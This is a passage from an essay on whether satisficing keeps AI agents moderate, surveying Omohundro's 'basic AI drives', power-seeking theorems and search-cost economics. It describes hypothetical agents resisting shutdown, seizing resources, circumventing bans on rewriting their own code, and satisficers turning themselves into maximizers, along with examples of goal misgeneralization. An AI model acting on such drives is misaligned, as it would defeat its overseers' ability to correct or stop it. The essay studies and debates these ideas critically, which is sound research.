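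The argument also assumes that the agent can compare any two options, which an agent with *incomplete* preferences can't always do. It may regard neither option as better and still not regard them as equal, like Simon's job-seeker who has no rate of exchange between salary and climate. Suppose this job-seeker has no preference between *A*, a well-paid job in a cold city, and *B*, a worse-paid job in a warm one. They prefer *A* to *A⁻*, the same job with $1 less pay, but a dollar is too little to give them a preference between *A⁻* and *B*. A dealer might therefore persuade them to swap *A* for *B* and then *B* for *A⁻*, leaving them a dollar worse off.

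The philosopher Elliott Thornley has argued that an agent can block this without completing its preferences, by following a rule against taking any option that is worse than one it has already given up. After giving up *A*, the job-seeker can keep *B* but can't accept *A⁻*, and so never suffers the sure loss. Such an agent maximizes no single utility function, so it is a counterexample to the claim that avoiding sure losses requires maximizing one. One drawback is that the agent has to remember what it gave up. Another is that once it refuses *A⁻*, it acts as though it preferred *B* to *A⁻*, which in practice closes some of the gap in its preferences.

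The argument from sure losses does not count against satisficing, because the two-valued pay-off in Simon's 1955 model is a valid utility function. The consistency of such a goal does not settle whether it keeps an agent's behaviour moderate.

### The drives of a chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that an AI with a harmless goal could still do harm. He was concerned about "drives", tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", and illustrated them with a robot whose goal was to play chess.

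If somebody turns off Omohundro's chess robot, it can play no more chess, so it has a reason to stop them. With more computers, money and energy it could play more or better chess, so it has a reason to acquire them, and its goal gives it no reason to avoid hurting others in the process. A faster algorithm would improve all its future play, so it has a reason to rewrite its own code. Omohundro thought a ban on this would be pointless, because the robot would treat it as one more problem to solve. If its designers gave it a revulsion against changing its own code, it might build a separate program to do the improved calculations.

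The robot also has a reason to keep its goal. An agent that loves books would resist a change that made it burn them, because the future would then go badly by its present standards. Omohundro allowed three exceptions. An agent's utility might depend on what its stored utility function contains, in which case altering the function could be the best way to satisfy it. An agent might gain by adopting a desire for revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off, and showing that desire to its enemies to deter them. And if the utility function takes up a lot of storage, the agent might delete parts it doesn't expect to need. He thought this last case unlikely, but of the three it matters most for agents with little memory.

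Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, based the resource drives on the observation that an agent can usually achieve better outcomes with more resources. This is true of a robot that wants to win as many games as possible, but it isn't obviously true of one that only wants to finish its current game, since that robot may have no use for more resources.

His definition of intelligence also matters. For him, an intelligent system takes the actions "most likely to accomplish that goal", whatever the goal is, whereas Newell's principle of rationality had the agent accept any action it knew would lead to its goal. A robot that somebody might unplug can never be quite certain of success, so it can nearly always find a way to improve its chances, like the traveller who would prefer a 99.9% chance of arriving by noon to a 99% one. Many of the drives depend on the system seeking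 such small improvements.

*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), posted by Responsible Intelligent Systems on a Utrecht University site, makes a different objection, that an algorithm's goal has meaning only within the search space in which its designers defined it. A chess program with a million times the computing power would just search more chess positions, since "acquire money" isn't a legal move. This seems right about Deep Blue, and it's a useful corrective to the idea that raw computing power gives a program broader goals. The critic anticipated that defenders would ask about algorithms with a wider search space, which is a fair question. An agent that can run any command on a networked computer has copying itself among its options from the start, so it lacks the boundary between the game and the world that kept Deep Blue harmless.

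### From reflexes to full rationality

Omohundro knew that no real system could be perfectly rational. Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, gave a formula for an ideal agent that, like AIXI, works through every possible future before it acts. With *S* possible observations, *A* possible actions and *N* turns, a straightforward calculation takes a number of steps proportional to

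$$N \, S^{N} A^{N}$$

With ten of each, that's 10²¹ steps, or about 32,000 years at a billion a second.

He therefore considered "rationally shaped" systems, which approximate the ideal as well as their computing resources allow. He argued that as resources grow, the best design passes through a natural series: direct responses to a stimulus, simple learning, memory for particular events, deliberation, reasoning about one's own reasoning, self-improvement and finally full rationality. He concluded that sufficiently powerful systems in this series still have all the drives. Weaker ones may be unable to act on their motivations at first, but "will be driven" to gain resources and improve themselves until they can.

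This is the most direct answer to Simon in the debate, because it treats limits on an agent's computing power as temporary. It works best in the middle of the series, where a system that deliberates about how to reach its goal can notice that a faster processor would help and plan to buy one.

The argument is much less convincing for weak systems. Rationally shaped systems closely resemble the bounded-optimal programs of Russell and Subramanian, whose best program for a slow mail sorter rejected every letter unread. That program is as rational as its machine allows, but it has no goal of its own and no plan to get a faster processor. If the post office replaces it with a better sorter, that is because the post office wants the improvement. A weak system can be driven to grow only if it already has goals and can reason about them, and the design that makes the best use of scarce computing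 power may have neither the goals nor the ability.

### A theorem about power

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom restated the drives as the thesis of instrumental convergence, which is how most people now discuss them. He claimed that some things would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list included survival, keeping one's goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Later writers have grouped most of these as power.

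In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) tried to find out how much of this can be proved. He represented the agent's situation as a tree in which the agent chooses the branch at some points, chance determines it at others, and each path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. He assumed that the agent maximizes expected utility and expects to go on doing so, but he assumed almost nothing about its goals. He treated its utility function as a random draw in which no outcome is favoured in advance, no set of preferences is ruled out, and the agent is almost certain to prefer some outcomes to others.

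Power, for Tarsney, is the ability to influence how likely the various outcomes are. An agent has more of it if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities. Suppose a robot cares only about the colour of a wall. In one storeroom it can pick up red or green paint, and in another red, green or blue. If the robot never likes two colours equally, there is a one-in-three chance that blue is its favourite, in which case it goes to the second room. Otherwise it doesn't mind, and Tarsney has it choose at random. So it picks the better-stocked room with probability

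$$\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

Tarsney proved the general result that if one position offers everything another does plus something extra, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the first.

He got certainty from a stronger kind of advantage, in which power grows in every direction. Suppose a poor robot can make any colour it likes 60% likely, with the other two at 20% each, while a rich one can make any colour 80% likely, with the others at 10% each. Whatever colours the robot prefers, it will now choose to be rich, and it will take some risk to become rich. A fussy robot that values red at 1 and the other colours at 0 gets 0.6 when poor and 0.8 when rich, so it would accept up to a 25% chance of ending up with a wall it hates. An easily pleased robot that likes both red and green, and minds only blue, gets 0.8 when poor and 0.9 when rich, so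 it would accept a risk of only about 11%.

Staying alive leaves an agent with at least as many possibilities as dying, because a dead agent can bring about only one set of probabilities, and a living one could usually get much the same result by doing nothing. Gaining information also leaves an agent with at least as many possibilities, because it can always ignore what it learns.

Tarsney also showed the idea's limits. Suppose there are three possible outcomes and an agent could be in either of two positions. In the first, it can rule out one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely. In the second, it can make any one outcome 60% likely, leaving the others at 20% each.

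| Agent | Expected utility if it can rule out one outcome | Expected utility if it can boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Values two outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Values one outcome at 1 and two at 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Which of two positions gives an agent more power depends on whether the agent is easy or hard to please, and Tarsney assumed ignorance about that. He proved that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents will tend to choose. Real choices mostly involve giving up some possibilities to gain others, so his positive results will seldom apply exactly. They matter most for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost for certain, because almost every agent would prefer that to practically everything else. He thought we might learn fairly little from the theorems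 in a world of many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and takes a lot of resources.

All of this describes an ideal agent. Tarsney's robot knows its own preferences, sees the whole decision tree and picks the best strategy without effort. He said that expected utility was a substantive assumption, and that he was sceptical of the argument from sure losses used to justify it. Extra options have a downside for a limited agent. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow pointed out in *Instrumental Convergence?* that a larger menu takes longer to think about, and that it isn't irrational to want to choose from a curated list. If a robot has to work out whether it likes blue, and doesn't expect to like it much, it has no reason to walk to the room with more options. Most versions of Simon's satisficer never compare whole menus.

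### Worth having and worth pursuing

Gallow mainly objected to the step from "power would be useful" to "the agent will seek it". He wrote that being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. He found the first half of Bostrom's thesis, about usefulness, plausible for some items on the list. The argument for catastrophe depends on the second half, about what the agent will do, and that depends on what it would have to give up, the risks and the alternatives.

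He investigated it with an imaginary superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Some desires would give Sia no reason to seek power. If all she wants is to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible, building up resources would only delay her. So he asked whether random desires make some choices more likely than others, and he found three biases. Sia tends to choose acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve her desires, and acts that give her more choices later. The first bias arises because a gamble between two outcomes can never be better than the better of the two, so if Sia can have either for certain, she never needs the gamble.

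Gallow found no such bias towards survival, better thinking, technology or resources. He denied that having more choices later is the same as having power, though the two may overlap in particular decisions. He concluded that the biases he did find give at best weak support to the view that catastrophe is the default outcome.

Gallow and Tarsney disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both assume an ideally rational agent with random goals, and both find that it tends to keep its options open. Tarsney thought this tendency captured an important truth about power, while Gallow thought it was much too weak for Bostrom's argument. They differ largely because they had different decisions in mind. If gaining power takes little sacrifice and expands every option, Tarsney's theorem applies. If it means giving something up, as it does for the would-be billionaire, assuming random desires doesn't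 establish whether the agent would seek power.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, divided the thesis more finely, into three claims. The first is that power would help many agents, the second is that many agents would pursue it, and the third is that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Only the third supports the fear of catastrophe. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

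He tested this distinction on a well-known theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In their model, an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. In one small example, it can go left into a room, go right into a slightly better connected room, or shut down, a state it can never leave. Turner and colleagues proved that, for any assignment of rewards to the states, at least as many ways of shuffling those rewards among the states favour entering a room as favour shutting down. They conjectured that optimal agents would generally resist deactivation and accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

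Thorstad objected partly that avoiding shutdown isn't the same as disempowering anyone. He also challenged the theorem by replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can wander among but never leave, counting sheep in each. Dreamland offers more options than either room, so by the same mathematics most agents would choose to count sheep. If that prediction is right, developers have an easy way to make agents safe. But if it's absurd, because a sensible agent would see that one sheep is much like another, then the number of states isn't a good guide to what agents want. Tarsney's theorem is open to a similar objection, since he treats every outcome alike before the draw.

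Thorstad pressed the point with an example about himself, a choice between helping an old lady across the road, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. If those values were swapped, he would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he only narrowly avoided becoming a robber, because he didn't acquire his values at random during his upbringing. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of ways to shuffle the values that would lead him to choose a crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

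This seems to me the most damaging objection to the theorems as predictions, and Tarsney largely conceded it in advance, writing that he had given no argument for treating the goals of actual AI agents as random or nearly random. His remaining disagreement with Thorstad is about the burden of proof. Thorstad thinks that a claim as strong as the permanent disempowerment of humanity needs an equally strong argument. Tarsney remarked that a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be "more than enough to worry about". A theorem that shows a modest bias toward power-seeking under idealized assumptions will meet Tarsney's standard but not Thorstad's.

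In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) had earlier raised another difficulty, which he called the wise fool problem. Theorists assume the agent is intelligent enough to overpower humanity, but they model its mind with simple forms of reinforcement learning that don't capture even human thought. A similar problem arises for limited agents, because theorists ignore the agent's limits when they work out what it wants, though Simon thought those limits determine how a real agent chooses.

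### Selection for achievement

The argument from selection avoids many of these objections because it doesn't depend on how the agent reasons. Suppose a developer starts with equal numbers of two kinds of agent, one that succeeds at 70% of its tasks and one that succeeds at 75%, and in each round makes copies in proportion to their successes. After 50 rounds, the better kind outnumbers the other by more than 30 to 1. Neither kind has to know any decision theory, and both could be satisficers.

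There are good reasons to expect this pressure. Tarsney expects people to choose to build increasingly agentic systems, because a system that can carry out a complex plan can replace human labour. Omohundro used the Israeli missile defence system Iron Dome to show why engineers would aim at expected utility in particular. A goal such as "prevent incoming missiles from causing harm" is less clear than it seems, because interceptions sometimes fail and each uses two $50,000 missiles, while many of the incoming rockets are inaccurate and cost a few hundred dollars. If a rocket has a 2% chance of doing $1 million of damage, the expected harm is $20,000, less than the $100,000 price of an interception, so it makes sense to let it fall. At 20%, the expected harm is $200,000 and the rocket is worth shooting down. Because lives are at stake, the designers want the calculation to be as good as they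 can make it.

The example shows only why engineers replace a pass-or-fail goal with a quantity once outcomes are uncertain. The resulting system just chooses which rockets to intercept. Like Simon's diet program, it maximizes within a narrow field, and nothing about the pressure to intercept rockets well would lead it to seek more missiles.

Selection also acts only on what the selectors can see. Omohundro himself said that markets and evolution select against only the weaknesses that somebody is exploiting. If an agent's preferences would let some dealer take its money, but it never meets such a dealer in training, training does not correct the flaw. Similarly, training gives no advantage to a habit of using extreme means if ordinary means already earn full marks, but it gives a large one if the tasks are hard, extreme means work and nobody marks them down. So selection for achievement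 favours strong optimization to the extent that the tests reward it, and a developer who also counted time, money and side effects would select for something else.

An agent's goal can also differ from the score its developers select for. In one experiment Thorstad describes, an agent trained to open chests with keys came to value keys. When it was put somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another system, rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head. Thorstad thinks these failures won't scale to catastrophe, because they come from very simple systems, and a system that has learned from most of human writing understands that a key is for opening things. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research, an example from Stuart Russell. It said no and gave sensible moral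 reasons.

The answer shows that the model can recognize a monstrous plan when somebody describes one to it. It's much weaker evidence about what an agent will do in the middle of a long task when nobody has asked it to judge its plan. The key collector is a slightly awkward example for both sides. Training for achievement failed to give it the goal its makers intended, but it did produce an agent that kept collecting keys long after it had enough.

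## Whether cheaper computation makes satisficing unnecessary

Omohundro thought limits on computing power were temporary, and expected agents to become more fully rational as those limits eased. Many economists explain satisficing in a way that supports him. They see a satisficer as a maximizer who takes into account the time, effort and money needed to search for something better. If searching required none of these, the satisficer would have no reason to settle for less than the best.

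### Counting the cost of search

The statistician I. J. Good was among the first to include the effort of thinking in the theory of rational choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he observed in 1952 that following the rules of rational behaviour takes time and effort, which real agents have an interest in limiting. An agent meets the resulting standard, which Good called Type II rationality, by maximizing expected utility after subtracting the utility lost by deliberating.

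Stigler (1961), in *The Economics of Information*, applied similar reasoning to shopping. Twenty-seven Chevrolet dealers in Chicago were asking between $2,350 and $2,515 for an identical car in February 1959, with a standard deviation of $42. A buyer who visits more dealers can expect a lower best price, but each further visit saves less than the one before. If prices follow a bell curve with that spread, Stigler's formulas imply that the second visit saves about $24 on average, the third about $12, the fifth about $5.60 and the tenth about $2.30. A buyer whose time and trouble cost $5 a visit should see five dealers. If a visit cost only $2.50, the buyer should see nine.

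Stigler's buyer fixes the number of visits in advance. It is better to decide after each visit whether to make another. Suppose that options are equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1, that each look costs *c*, and that the searcher can always go back to the best option found so far, worth *z*. The next option will beat it with probability 1 − *z*, and by (1 − *z*)/2 on average when it does. By the rule that Caplin and colleagues worked out, the searcher should stop once the average gain no longer covers the cost:

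$$\frac{(1-z)^2}{2} = c \quad\Longrightarrow\quad z^{*} = 1-\sqrt{2c}$$

Each look has a probability of 1 − *z*\* of finding an option that good, so the search takes 1/√(2*c*) looks on average.

| Cost of a look | Stopping threshold | Average number of looks | Average value of the option taken | Average total cost of looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.005 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
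| 0.00005 | 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 | 0.005 |

When each look costs 0.02, this searcher gains 0.8 on average after search costs. A searcher who must choose the number of looks in advance does best with six, and gains only 0.74 on average. So the first searcher, though a maximizer, uses an aspiration level and differs from Simon's chooser only in having calculated it.

On this view, satisficing fades as computing gets cheaper. In the last row, where each look costs a 400th of what it does in the first, the searcher holds out for an option within 1% of the best possible. The change is gradual because the cost of a look has to fall by a factor of four to halve the gap between the threshold and the top of the scale.

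Simon's own theory points the same way, since a satisficer's standard should rise if cheaper computing makes good options easier to find. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon (1996) wrote that real economic actors accept good-enough options "not because less is preferred to more but because there is no choice." This seems to concede that an agent with the choice would choose the best option. His case for satisficing then depends on his claim, in the same sentence, that real-world optimization is impossible "with or without computers".

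### Costs that the searcher doesn't know

The searcher in the table knew the cost of each look and the spread of the options' values, but Simon had objected that real searchers have to estimate both. Todd and Gigerenzer (2003) take the objection further in *Bounding rationality to the world*. To calculate the best stopping point, a searcher would have to foresee what more searching would bring, what it would cost, and which opportunities would disappear in the meantime. They argue that this can demand more of an agent than the textbook theory does, since that theory gives the agent all its information free.

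Stigler conceded part of this. He wrote that a buyer entering a wholly new market has no idea how much prices vary, and so no idea how much searching is rational. He supposed that such a buyer would estimate the spread while searching, and left the details to others. He also thought the case was unusual, because buyers generally know something about a market before they enter it.

When examining an option takes less computation, not knowing how good the best option is becomes more dangerous. Suppose the best option is worth 0.95, but the searcher believes that values go up to 1. With a threshold of 0.8 or 0.9, it will still find an acceptable option after an average of about 6 or 19 looks, respectively. With a threshold of 0.99, which was the right one when looks took very little computation, it will search forever.

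But when each look takes less computation, the mistake is also easier to discover. If values went up to 1, the chance of seeing 100 options in a row below 0.95 would be only 0.6%. At the lowest search cost in the table, those 100 looks cost 0.005 in total. A searcher that revised its beliefs would soon lower its threshold. So when an agent can sample repeatedly from the same source, Simon's objection gets weaker as computing gets cheaper.

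Faster computers don't weaken the case for satisficing when finding or testing an option takes more than computation. A house seller who gets one offer a day has to wait a day for the next one, and a trial of a new drug may take years. The case also holds for decisions that an agent makes only once, because there is no earlier sample to learn from. Simon pointed out that a company can usually make only a rough guess at how its prices would affect its sales, and that it often has to invent the products it is choosing between.

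### Deciding how long to decide

Working out when to stop also takes effort. In the table it takes one square root, but in a real decision it could take more effort than the search. An agent that accounted for all its effort would have to decide how much to spend on finding the right stopping point, then how much to spend on that decision, and so on without end.

The statistician Leonard Savage raised a closely related problem in a 1967 passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. Expected utility theory requires people to act on everything that follows logically from what they know, so someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π should compute it, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking without creating a paradox. He suspected that it couldn't but was unable to prove it.

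The regress does show that no agent can justify every step by calculation, so at some point it has to use a rule it hasn't evaluated. Todd and Gigerenzer describe one that needs no evaluation at the time of use, which is to stop looking for information as soon as something favours one option over the other. Russell and Subramanian's designer meets the same regress when looking for the best program.

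It is a much weaker reason to think that satisficing will last. The most an agent could gain by deliberating better about its search shrinks as each look takes less from its payoff. In the table, when each look subtracts 0.005, the searcher nets 0.9 on average, so no better method could add more than 0.1. When each look subtracts 0.00005, no better method could add more than 0.01. The agent can then satisfice about its own deliberation, using a rough rule for how long to think, and still come very close to the best option.

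### Options that multiply faster than computers speed up

Many problems have too many possible solutions to list. Newell and Simon's formula for search trees implies that a faster machine can't search much deeper when the tree branches at every step. With 32 choices a turn, a chess program can look only two turns further ahead on a machine a thousand times faster, and four turns further on one a million times faster.

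The travelling-salesman problem is much the same. The machine that needed nearly two years to list every route through 20 cities would finish in about a minute if it were a million times faster. But in nearly two years, the faster machine could list every route through only 24 cities.

This argument applies to listing the possible solutions, and some problems have a structure that makes listing unnecessary. Newell and Simon gave the example of linear programming, where the search doesn't branch and every step leads towards the solution. They contrasted it with scheduling and the travelling-salesman problem, where a program can seldom avoid searching a tree. Researchers later found some usable structure in the travelling-salesman problem too, and the methods that exploit it helped far more than faster machines could have.

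Checkers once required satisficing but has since been solved. Arthur Samuel's 1950s program played it with rules of thumb. In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues announced in *Checkers Is Solved* that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, but their proof took only about 10¹⁴ calculations because most positions have no bearing on the result. Chess has roughly 10⁴⁴ positions, and nobody has solved it.

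Cheaper computing improves both routes Simon saw for analysts. It allows exact solutions to more detailed models, and wider searches of models that are still too detailed to solve exactly. It also adds new options. Simon reported that AI programs were starting to generate designs, whereas earlier methods could only choose from an existing list. A company with such a program has many more possible products to consider.

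There will therefore probably always be problems where an agent can't prove that it has found the best option. This may not reassure people who worry about strong optimization. An agent that examines a billion plans out of 10³⁰ hasn't maximized, but the best plan it finds may still be far better than any a person would think of, and may affect the world as drastically as the optimal plan would.

### When ignoring information helps

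The psychologists Todd and Gigerenzer argue that using less information and less processing can sometimes give more accurate answers, whereas the arguments so far have treated a simple rule as a way to save computation. They build on Simon's comparison of rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, in which one blade is the structure of the task and the other is the person's ability to compute. A simple rule works when it fits the task, whether or not the person could have managed a more complicated one.

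Someone who has to say which of two cities is larger, and has heard of only one, can use the recognition heuristic and guess the familiar one. In reported experiments, at least 90% of participants did this when recognition was a good guide.

A small calculation shows how knowing less can help. Suppose a quiz asks which city is larger in each of the 45 pairs from a list of ten. When a person recognizes only one city in a pair, choosing it is right 80% of the time. When they recognize both, choosing from what else they know is right 60% of the time. Someone who has heard of five of the cities can use recognition on 25 pairs, guesses on 10, and uses other knowledge on 10. They get 20 + 5 + 6 = 31 right on average, while someone who has heard of all ten gets only 27. The result depends on an environment in which people hear about large cities more often than small ones, and it reverses if the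 person knows enough about the cities.

Ignoring information can also help because data contain random variation as well as patterns. Statisticians divide prediction error into bias, which comes from using a rule too rigid to fit the patterns, and variance, which comes from fitting the random variation. Suppose a manager wants to estimate a shop's average daily sales and has four days of records. The true averages of shops in the chain vary around the chain's average with a standard deviation of 5, and each shop's sales vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 20. The manager can use the shop's own records or ignore them and use the chain's average.

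| Days of records | Average squared error using the shop's own records | Average squared error using the chain's average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 25 |
| 16 | 25 | 25 |
| 64 | 6.25 | 25 |

The manager does much better to ignore the shop's own records when they cover four days, but they are the better guide when they cover more than 16. A faster computer wouldn't change either figure, because it can't supply the missing days of records.

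Defenders of maximizing can reasonably reply that a statistician who knew both standard deviations could combine the two estimates, giving the chain's average four times the weight of the shop's four days. This would reduce the error to 20, lower than with either method alone. An ideal reasoner never does worse on average for having more information, because it can give poor information very little weight. But the statistician needs to know the two standard deviations, and four days of records from one shop provide little information about them.

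The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that on small data sets, formulas that weight every factor equally commonly predict better than formulas with weights fitted to the data. The psychologist Robyn Dawes drew attention to such formulas in 1979. In one, he predicted whether couples were happy by subtracting how often they argued from how often they made love. Only two of 30 happily married couples argued more often than they made love, while all 12 unhappy couples did. Dawes claimed only that simple formulas come close to fitted ones and take less effort. No single simple formula does well on every data set, so somebody has to choose a suitable one.

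The best-known test of this kind comes from finance. The standard theory of investment shows how to divide money between assets to get the best return for a given risk. With 25 assets, the investor has to estimate 350 numbers: the average return on each asset, how much each return varies, and how each pair of returns moves together. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared 14 versions of this approach, several of which corrected for errors in the estimates, with splitting the money equally. They tested the methods on seven sets of market data, judging each one on periods later than those it had used for its estimates.

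None of the 14 optimizing methods consistently beat the equal split on return relative to risk, value to a cautious investor, or the amount of trading required. The researchers calculated that, with returns like those of the US stock market, the optimizing approach would need about 3,000 months of data (250 years) to do better with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. A computer can find the best split for any given set of estimates almost instantly, so more computing power would not have helped.

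Other researchers think the test was unfair to optimization. *In Defense of Optimization* (2010), by Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington, argues that optimized portfolios usually do better than equal splits if investors estimate returns from longer periods or make simple, sensible assumptions about them. This fits the example of the shops, where the fuller method did better once it had enough data or sound prior knowledge.

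These results show that some limits on agents come from missing knowledge, which cheaper computation doesn't supply. They don't show that simple methods are better in general. Large language models, for example, have billions of parameters and predict text far better than small models do, partly because they learn from an enormous amount of it. An agent that ignores information also isn't necessarily satisficing. An investor who splits money equally among assets may want the highest return possible and use the simple rule because it is the best available way of getting it. A very capable maximizer would use simple rules wherever they worked better.

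### Chess as a test

Simon used chess more than any other game to argue that problem solvers must be selective, and chess programs have since benefited from much cheaper computing. In their 1975 lecture, Newell and Simon said that some people still hoped to build a computer fast enough to play good chess by brute force, and admitted that nothing known about the game ruled this out. But programs that searched as many as a million branches were playing like competent amateurs, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred. Newell and Simon called the poor prospects of brute force one of the important empirical findings of research on chess programs.

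Newell and Simon expected progress to come from knowledge. Research on chess masters suggested that a master can recognize about 50,000 patterns on the board, each linked to ideas about what to do. A player who recognizes a position needs to search less, which fits Simon's small trial of 1955.

Deep Blue disproved the forecast in 1997 by beating Garry Kasparov 3½ to 2½ while examining well over 100 million positions a second. It skipped lines that couldn't affect its choice, searched some promising lines much further than others, and used chess knowledge from its engineers and several grandmasters, so it wasn't purely a brute-force machine. But it relied on speed to a degree that Newell and Simon had thought unpromising, and it played far better than a competent amateur.

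AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, partly vindicated Newell and Simon's view that a chess master's knowledge picks out the moves worth examining. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (2018), by David Silver and colleagues, describes how the program started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, and used its trained neural network to choose which moves to examine.

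AlphaZero needed an enormous amount of computing to learn to search selectively. It played 44 million training games of chess, generated on thousands of specialized processors. Cheaper computation made this training possible, and the knowledge AlphaZero gained from it made a larger search unnecessary. AlphaZero still examined more positions in a hundredth of a second than a grandmaster would consider for a move.

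Newell and Simon were right that strong play benefits from selective search, but they underestimated how well a fast program could play with little of it. The history gives less support to satisficing. Deep Blue and AlphaZero each used the time they had and then played the move their search favoured most, rather than stopping at the first move that met a set standard. Although both were limited agents that could not prove their moves were best, their engineers saw no reason to give them an aspiration level. A program that must beat strong opponents gains by searching further while it has time left.

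### How long a reasoning model should think

Developers of language models that write out a chain of reasoning before answering now face Stigler's problem. Each additional step takes time and money, so someone has to decide when the model should stop.

Additional reasoning often helps. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) crudely prolonged a model's reasoning by adding the word "Wait" when it was about to finish. The model then carried on, sometimes correcting a mistake. Its success rate on 30 problems from a mathematics competition rose from 50% to 57%. That is only two more problems, so it is weak evidence by itself, but many other researchers have found that longer reasoning improves results in mathematics.

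Soumya Suvra Ghosal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, prolonged the reasoning of several models and found that accuracy first rose and then fell. They got better results by using the same amount of computation for several independent attempts and taking the most common answer.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues looked for tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. In one task, models had to say how many fruits a person with an apple and an orange has, with an irrelevant statement about probabilities added. Some models became more likely to get such questions wrong as they reasoned for longer, because they tried to use the irrelevant detail. In another task, models had to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. With little reasoning, they relied mostly on hours of study, the best predictor.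 With more reasoning, some gave weight to facts that had little to do with grades. This is the same mistake as fitting accidental patterns in the data, and giving the models a few worked examples largely corrected it.

These researchers chose the tasks to expose failures, and developers have since replaced the models tested, so the particular mistakes may no longer occur. But the experiments point to an assumption in the search-cost model that doesn't always hold. Stigler's buyer loses only the cost of the visit by going to another dealer, because the buyer can compare prices and keep the lowest. An AI model that reasons for longer, however, may abandon a right answer for a wrong one if it can't tell which is better. Such a model has a best time to stop even if computation is free.

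OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, included a practical answer to the question of how long to spend deciding how long to think. In ChatGPT, a component called a router quickly sent each request either to a fast model or to one that reasoned at length. OpenAI trained the router partly on which answers users preferred and which were correct. The router applied this learned rule instead of calculating the costs and benefits of thinking about each request. This stops the regress in the same way as Todd and Gigerenzer's simple rules.

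Extra attempts are much safer when a reliable test exists. A proof checker can reject every faulty proof, and a programmer's tests can reject much faulty code. The model, or a program running it, can then make thousands of attempts and keep the first that passes. Cheaper computation raises the chance of success on hard problems without changing the standard that the test's author set.

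## Whether a good-enough goal keeps an agent's behaviour moderate

The company that doubled its sales by buying every competitor met a good-enough goal by drastic means. How likely a good-enough goal is to lead to such outcomes depends partly on what kind of agent has it.

### Agents that want ten paperclips

Simon's satisficer examines options one at a time and takes the first that is good enough. Writers on AI safety usually use the word for an agent that accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a threshold, which can be called a "threshold satisficer". They often leave open how it finds the plans. People also sometimes use "satisficer" for a maximizer with a pass-or-fail goal. Such an agent doesn't care about having more than enough, but it tries to make its chance of having enough as high as possible.

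The standard example is an AI that makes paperclips. Suppose an agent needs about ten and could follow any of these plans:

| Plan | Average number of paperclips | Chance of at least ten |
|---|---|---|
| Make ten and stop | 9.2 | 92% |
| Make ten, then keep checking and replacing them | 9.99 | 99.9% |
| Build a machine that makes as many as possible | 1 billion | 99% |

An ordinary maximizer that values every paperclip equally builds the machine. A maximizer with a pass-or-fail goal keeps checking, unless it finds a plan that is more certain to succeed. A threshold satisficer with a target of nine expected paperclips accepts any of the three plans. Simon's satisficer, with the same target, takes the first one it thinks of.

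### Building a maximizer also passes

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), the philosopher Stuart Armstrong argued that a satisficer could reach its target by rewriting itself as a maximizer. The satisficer in his example has a target of nine expected paperclips, so it is content once it is 90% sure of having made ten. If it has a strategy that reaches the target, a maximizer in its place would do at least as well, because wherever the two would choose differently, the maximizer's choice has the higher expected utility. For an agent that can edit its own code, this might even be easier, since "become a maximizer" could be a much shorter plan than a detailed strategy for making paperclips. Armstrong concluded that people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless their designers have found a very well-made rule that forbids the change.

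The argument shows only that the threshold satisficer may become a maximizer, which is weaker than the title. If the satisficer can reach its target without changing, it has no reason to prefer becoming a maximizer. Several readers made this point in the comments, and Armstrong replied that staying a satisficer might not be enough to reach the target.

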